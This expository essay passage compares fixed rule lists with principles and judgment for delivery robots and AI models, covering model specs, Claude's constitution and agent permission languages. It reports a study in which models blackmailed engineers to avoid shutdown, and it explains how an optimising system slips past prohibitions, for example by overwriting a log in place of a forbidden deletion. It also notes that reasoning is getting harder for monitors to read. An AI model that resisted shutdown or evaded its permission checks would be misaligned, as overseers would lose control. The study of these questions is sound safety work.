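The second set of definitions is harder to write. Marron and colleagues call an event unexpected if the system has no representation for that kind of event, or can't match the event to the representation it has. A robot being carried in someone's arms fits the first description. A fire hose that the software labels "path clear" may fit the second, but the rule "slow down" would not apply because the software has found a match.

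One of Marron and colleagues' suggestions is to record an object's properties without forcing it into a class. The robot could store "long, raised and lying across the path" and slow down for anything with those properties, whether or not it was a hose. They also want a machine to notice when an action doesn't have the expected result, so that it doesn't behave like a fly that keeps hitting the same window. The Cruise car's spinning wheel triggered this kind of response, but only after the car had been dragging the woman for about four seconds.

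Slowing down can work even with a poor detector. If the robots' operators had to respond to every alarm, a false alarm every 20 seconds would overwhelm them. If each alarm instead only halved the robot's speed for ten seconds, and the alarms were independent, the robot would be slow about 40% of the time and its trips would take 25% longer. At half speed, it would also stop in 25 centimeters instead of 98. The same rule would be much riskier on a freeway, where a car that slows down without warning may surprise the driver behind.

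Marron and colleagues report no experiments. They compiled their proposals from discussions with scientists and professionals and a workshop for students, and they call the list preliminary. Spacecraft safe mode has a long record as a general response to conditions that no specific rule covers, but only in a setting with no traffic. To test the rule on a sidewalk, a company could have an outside team stage 20 situations unknown to the robot's makers and run each one both with and without the rule. The makers would have to define "not understood" beforehand, and the company would also have to count how often the robot slowed down unnecessarily on ordinary trips.

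## Principles and judgment instead of longer lists

A rule like "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down" gives a machine one response to many causes. The machine's makers could go further by explaining what their rules are for and leaving every case the rules don't cover to the machine's judgment, as employers have always had to do with the people they hire.

### Contracts with gaps

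Suppose a courier's contract requires him to deliver every parcel by six o'clock. If he drove over a fire hose at a fire, he couldn't excuse himself by pointing out that the contract doesn't mention hoses. Courts read into a contract terms that both sides would obviously have accepted, and the courier already knows what his employer and the fire department expect of him.

Economists and legal scholars call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't specify the intended behavior in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) says that contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be. It describes the same problem in AI, where the *reward function*, the formula designers give a system to score its behavior, differs from what the designers, the users and other affected people value. The paper proposes research on AI that can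 connect an incomplete contract with the laws and norms around it, as the courier does.

Language models have since learned a great deal about norms from text, and most would probably advise against driving over a fire hose. But the courier can also lose his job or be sued if he doesn't comply. Those threats have little effect on a robot, so its training has to both teach it what people expect and make it act accordingly.

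Contracts also deal with gaps by settling who decides. In a 1986 theory by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, the owner of an asset decides on every use of it that the contract leaves open. If a lease on a truck doesn't mention painting it, the owner decides whether the renter may do so, even if nobody thought of painting when the lease was written. The delivery robot's makers could likewise fill the "anything else" column with "the operator decides". This works until the operator can't answer, as in the San Francisco outage, and then the robot needs some judgment of its own.

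### When the machine finds the gap itself

A robot can encounter fire hoses and street fairs whatever its goal. If it searches for ways to reach that goal, its own plans can also produce events that no one listed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, named this problem. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that if a system ranks option X highest and its makers add a penalty meant to exclude X, the system may next choose the most similar option that escapes the penalty.

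Suppose the delivery robot searches 1,000 possible routes for the fastest one. The best sidewalk route takes 15 minutes. Ten others are faster, but they run through buildings the robot shouldn't enter. The two fastest go through a hotel lobby (9 minutes) and a hospital corridor (10 minutes). After the hotel complains, the makers forbid the lobby, and the robot takes the hospital corridor. The table compares this robot with one that picks any permitted route at random.

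| Shortcuts forbidden | Shortcuts left | A random choice takes one | A search for the fastest takes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 100% |
| 5 | 5 of 995 | 0.5% | 100% |
| 9 | 1 of 991 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 0 of 990 | 0% | 0% |

Forbidding nine of the ten shortcuts removes about nine-tenths of the danger from random choices and none of the danger from a search.

The search also makes statistical estimates of unseen cases unreliable. If the robot has cut through the lobby 10,000 times, its log contains only one type of violation. No type appears exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the probability of a new type is zero. But once the makers forbid the lobby, the next trip is certain to produce a new type.

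A list of *permitted* routes works much better. A rule that allows only mapped sidewalks excludes all ten shortcuts, including any the makers never noticed. The search can then exploit only what the list doesn't restrict, such as how closely the robot passes pedestrians.

The makers could also put their reason into the score by adding a minute for each person the robot disturbs. The lobby route, with 30 people, then scores 39. The hospital corridor, with eight, scores 18, and an empty sidewalk scores 15, so the robot takes the sidewalk. But if the software counts only people who are standing, and seven of the eight in the corridor are lying on stretchers, the corridor scores 11 and the robot goes that way. A search for the lowest score tends to pick routes that the formula scores too low, so an aim written as a formula can fail much as a list of prohibitions does. Supporters of judgment want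 the machine to understand what the formula is for.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has added a note on such workarounds to the *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave. The note says that the model should not circumvent prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. This covers workarounds that nobody has listed, but to apply it, the model has to know why a prohibition exists. Using the hospital corridor circumvents the ban on the lobby if the makers wanted to keep the robot out of buildings, but not if they only wanted to satisfy that particular hotel.

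### How two AI companies divide rules from judgment

Nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask of a language model, so its developers can't rely on anything like the robot's table. Developers around the world have begun to publish *model specs*, documents like OpenAI's that describe intended behavior. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that these documents are increasingly important but there is little independent guidance on how to write them.

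Anthropic relies mostly on the judgment of its Claude models. The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* focuses on factors and priorities for Claude to weigh, because Anthropic wants it to find the best action in situations that rules fail to anticipate. The company compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use their judgment instead of following a checklist. It also explains its reasons, hoping that Claude will understand them and ideally agree.

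Anthropic also argues that a model can learn more from a rule than how to follow it. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic. A model that learned to do this even when it didn't help the person might also learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. It could then behave worse in situations unrelated to the rule.

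The constitution also has a short list of *hard constraints*, things Claude should never do, such as help make weapons capable of mass casualties. In its announcement of the constitution, Anthropic says that firm rules make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, but warns that a model can apply them badly in unanticipated situations. The constitution limits this danger partly by reserving the constraints for flagrant cases, in which Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing what they forbid. It leaves doubtful cases to Claude's judgment, a division similar to Hart's between a rule's clear core and its uncertain edges.

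The hard constraints also forbid actions instead of requiring results. Claude can therefore always satisfy all of them by refusing, so no situation can force it to break one to keep another. Refusing may still do harm, as in the Lappeenranta heating failure.

OpenAI gives written rules a larger role. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an article from March, describes a *chain of command* that determines which instructions take priority. It also divides the Spec's own guidance by who can override it:

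| Guidance | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | Neither users nor developers | Don't help anyone make a bomb |
| User-level defaults | A user or developer, by explicit instruction | Be truthful and objective |
| Guidelines | A user or developer, even by implication | Tone and style |

A default in this sense is the model's best guess at what people want when they haven't stated a preference. For gray areas, the Spec has *decision rubrics*, or considerations to balance. On side effects, for example, the model should favor reversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal and avoid bad surprises, while still trying to finish the task quickly and well. Short examples show how to apply the principles near difficult boundaries.

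On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired most of the detailed style guidance and added a section on using context to work out what people intend. Most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

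The new version warns against two opposite mistakes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't foresee, while one that privately decides what a user "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. The model should therefore point out what a user may have overlooked, without treating its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has made. For example, if someone asks it to send an angry email, it can suggest waiting, but it shouldn't act as if the person has changed their mind.

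Under another new rule, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, a model that mistook a company's live database for a practice copy might delete it.

Mowshowitz thinks the difference between the two companies has, if anything, widened, because OpenAI still writes principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples are overdetermined, with several considerations pointing to the same answer. This seems a serious weakness in a document meant to guide judgment, because a model can extend an example to an unlisted case only if it can tell which consideration decided it.

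### Looking for gaps in a model spec

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested model specs with more than 300,000 generated scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another. They compared the responses of 12 leading models and found contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and guidance too coarse to separate better responses from worse ones. The models violated specifications 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly.

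Disagreement can therefore point to a gap that nobody has named, and it takes little effort to measure. But many violations may still occur where the models agree. Suppose they disagree strongly in 100 of 1,000 scenarios, and the other 900 have a violation rate of 2%, or 18 violations. The 100 contain 10 violations if their rate is five times as high, and 26 if it is 13 times as high. Reviewing the 100 first is efficient in either case, but stopping there would miss between two-fifths and two-thirds of all violations.

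The method also can't reveal a mistake that all 12 models share, which is a real possibility because they learned from similar text. Its scenarios come from conflicts between values that someone has already named. Like the simulator searches for unknown hazards, it is therefore better at finding new combinations of known elements than new kinds of elements.

### Training on reasons

A model spec can't help with unlisted cases unless training gets its principles across. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked at how to do this. Earlier research had put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training material:

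- *Good responses to similar dilemmas* cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%.
- *The same responses with ethical deliberation added* cut it from 22% to 3%.
- *Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas* looked much less like the test, because the AI was not the one in trouble. But 3 million tokens of it (a token is a short piece of text) worked as well as 85 million tokens of material that imitated the test.

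The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behavior. Anthropic suggests that this material works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers.

The company's released models also support this conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on cases like the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. This evidence is weaker because those models differ in other ways too. The comparison between 15% and 3% is closer to a controlled experiment, although adding deliberation also makes each training example longer, which might explain some of the benefit.

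Even the better methods may not generalize far enough. Lindsey (2026), a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed only that some training generalizes better than other training. OpenAI similarly warns that a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

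So the case for judgment is stronger than it was in 2018, but it depends on how a model trained on a constitution actually behaves, which has to be tested again for each new model. An engineer can't know this from reading the constitution, the way she can know from reading the robot's table what the robot will do when its battery runs low.

### Robots that ask a language model

Robot planners usually work with a fixed list of actions, each with its preconditions and effects. Suppose a household robot has to serve water, and its planner specifies only that water goes into a clean cup. If every cup is dirty, the planner finds no plan.

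In *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds* (2023), Ding, Zhang and colleagues connected such a planner to GPT-3, an early large language model. Their system, COWP, first uses GPT-3 to check whether a situation prevents the current plan from working. If it does, COWP prompts GPT-3 for something to use instead (for example, a glass for drinking water), adds the answer to the planner's knowledge, and runs the planner again. The researchers collected 1,085 situations that could interrupt everyday tasks, and COWP had a higher success rate than the other methods they tested.

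GPT-3 is far behind current models, but later systems still divide the work this way. The workshop robot of Meng and colleagues had to deal with a cup that became empty on the way. Language models generated its proposals too, and formal methods then checked each one. The language model supplies possibilities that no engineer listed, and the planner or checker limits the robot to actions it can perform.

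Something still has to prompt the question. COWP can look for a substitute only after the robot has registered that the cups are dirty.

### The case for keeping the list

People can plan around a machine that follows a list of rules. If a delivery robot always stops for a raised hand, firefighters can learn that and rely on it. A robot that usually does something sensible is harder to work with, even if its decisions are better on average, because firefighters have to keep watching it.

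A list also lets people identify violations. A video can show whether a robot broke the rule "stop at police tape", but if the rule is "act with care", the company can defend almost anything afterward. OpenAI similarly argues that if its Spec were reduced to "be helpful and safe", people would have no specific rules to debate and the model would make all the decisions. It also argues that intelligence doesn't remove the need for rules, because it doesn't determine how to trade one value against another, and that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable.

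Testers can turn specific rules into specific tests. OpenAI says it measures compliance by having an automated grader, the model GPT-5 Thinking, compare responses with the Spec. To check the grader's rubrics, staff write sample responses, have people label them as compliant or not, and look for disagreements between the rubrics and the labels.

Principles can be audited too. In an article featured in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany points out that many parts of Claude's constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules. But he thinks its definitions, examples and ranked priorities often provide concrete tools for interpreting Claude's decisions, and that it contributes to transparency in a field where secrecy is normal.

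An auditor may find it increasingly hard to see how a model reached a decision, though. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. This is one reason his team is developing tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly, which an auditor would not need for inspecting a table.

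Judgment can also go wrong in cases that a list handles well. Suppose the robot's table gives a bad response in 100 of every 100,000 situations, and a model's judgment would be right in 80 of those 100. The model would still make 20 mistakes there, plus any in the 99,900 ordinary situations. If all mistakes are equally bad, judgment is better than the table only if it makes fewer than 80 mistakes in the ordinary situations, or about one in 1,250. The best models in *Humanity's First Exam* were far less consistent than that, although its questions targeted models' weak points.

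### Combining prohibitions with judgment

One way to combine the two is to follow the list where it applies and use judgment otherwise. In the example above, suppose the robot recognizes half of the 100 bad cases as unlisted. The table still fails in the other 50, and judgment fails in 10 of the recognized 50, so the robot makes 60 mistakes instead of 100. Ordinary situations add no mistakes if the robot never takes one for an unlisted case. The combination helps only when the robot recognizes that no listed case fits.

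Claude's constitution and the Model Spec mostly rely on the model's judgment in all situations, with a few prohibitions limiting what it may conclude. Nobody has to detect that a situation is unlisted, and the prohibitions need to cover only the worst outcomes. The drawback is that the model can make errors of judgment in ordinary cases too.

The wording of a prohibition matters more when the system is good at searching, because a ban on a particular means, such as the hotel lobby, leaves similar means for it to find. Banning the harm itself, such as moving while someone is touching the wheels, leaves fewer of them, but the robot then needs a reliable way to detect the harm.

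Rule languages for *software agents*, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a file system, apply fixed rules to a model's judgment from outside. The model decides what to try, and a separate program checks the attempt before it takes effect. The result for an unlisted action depends on the language's default:

- *AgentSpec*, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in 2025, has rules that consist of a triggering event, conditions to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. An action that triggers no rule goes ahead.
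- *Cedar*, a language for access rules that Amazon released in 2023, denies a request unless at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. A developer who puts it between an agent and its tools therefore blocks every unlisted action.

These correspond to the permissive and restrictive readings of an operational design domain discussed earlier. The restrictive default is safer for an agent that searches for ways to finish its task, for the same reason that a list of permitted routes was safer. But it also blocks useful actions that nobody thought to permit, so people will be tempted to write broad permissions.

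A broad permission can cover actions that nobody listed. Suppose the delivery company's agent may write files but not delete them. To get rid of a log, it can overwrite the log with an empty file, and the rule program will count this as a permitted write. A permission to run any program would cover far more, because the rule program would treat every program the agent could write as the same action. The company can split such tools into narrower ones, but then it again faces the problem of completing a list. It can also have the agent's model consider why the deletion rule exists, though this relies on the judgment that the rules were supposed to limit.
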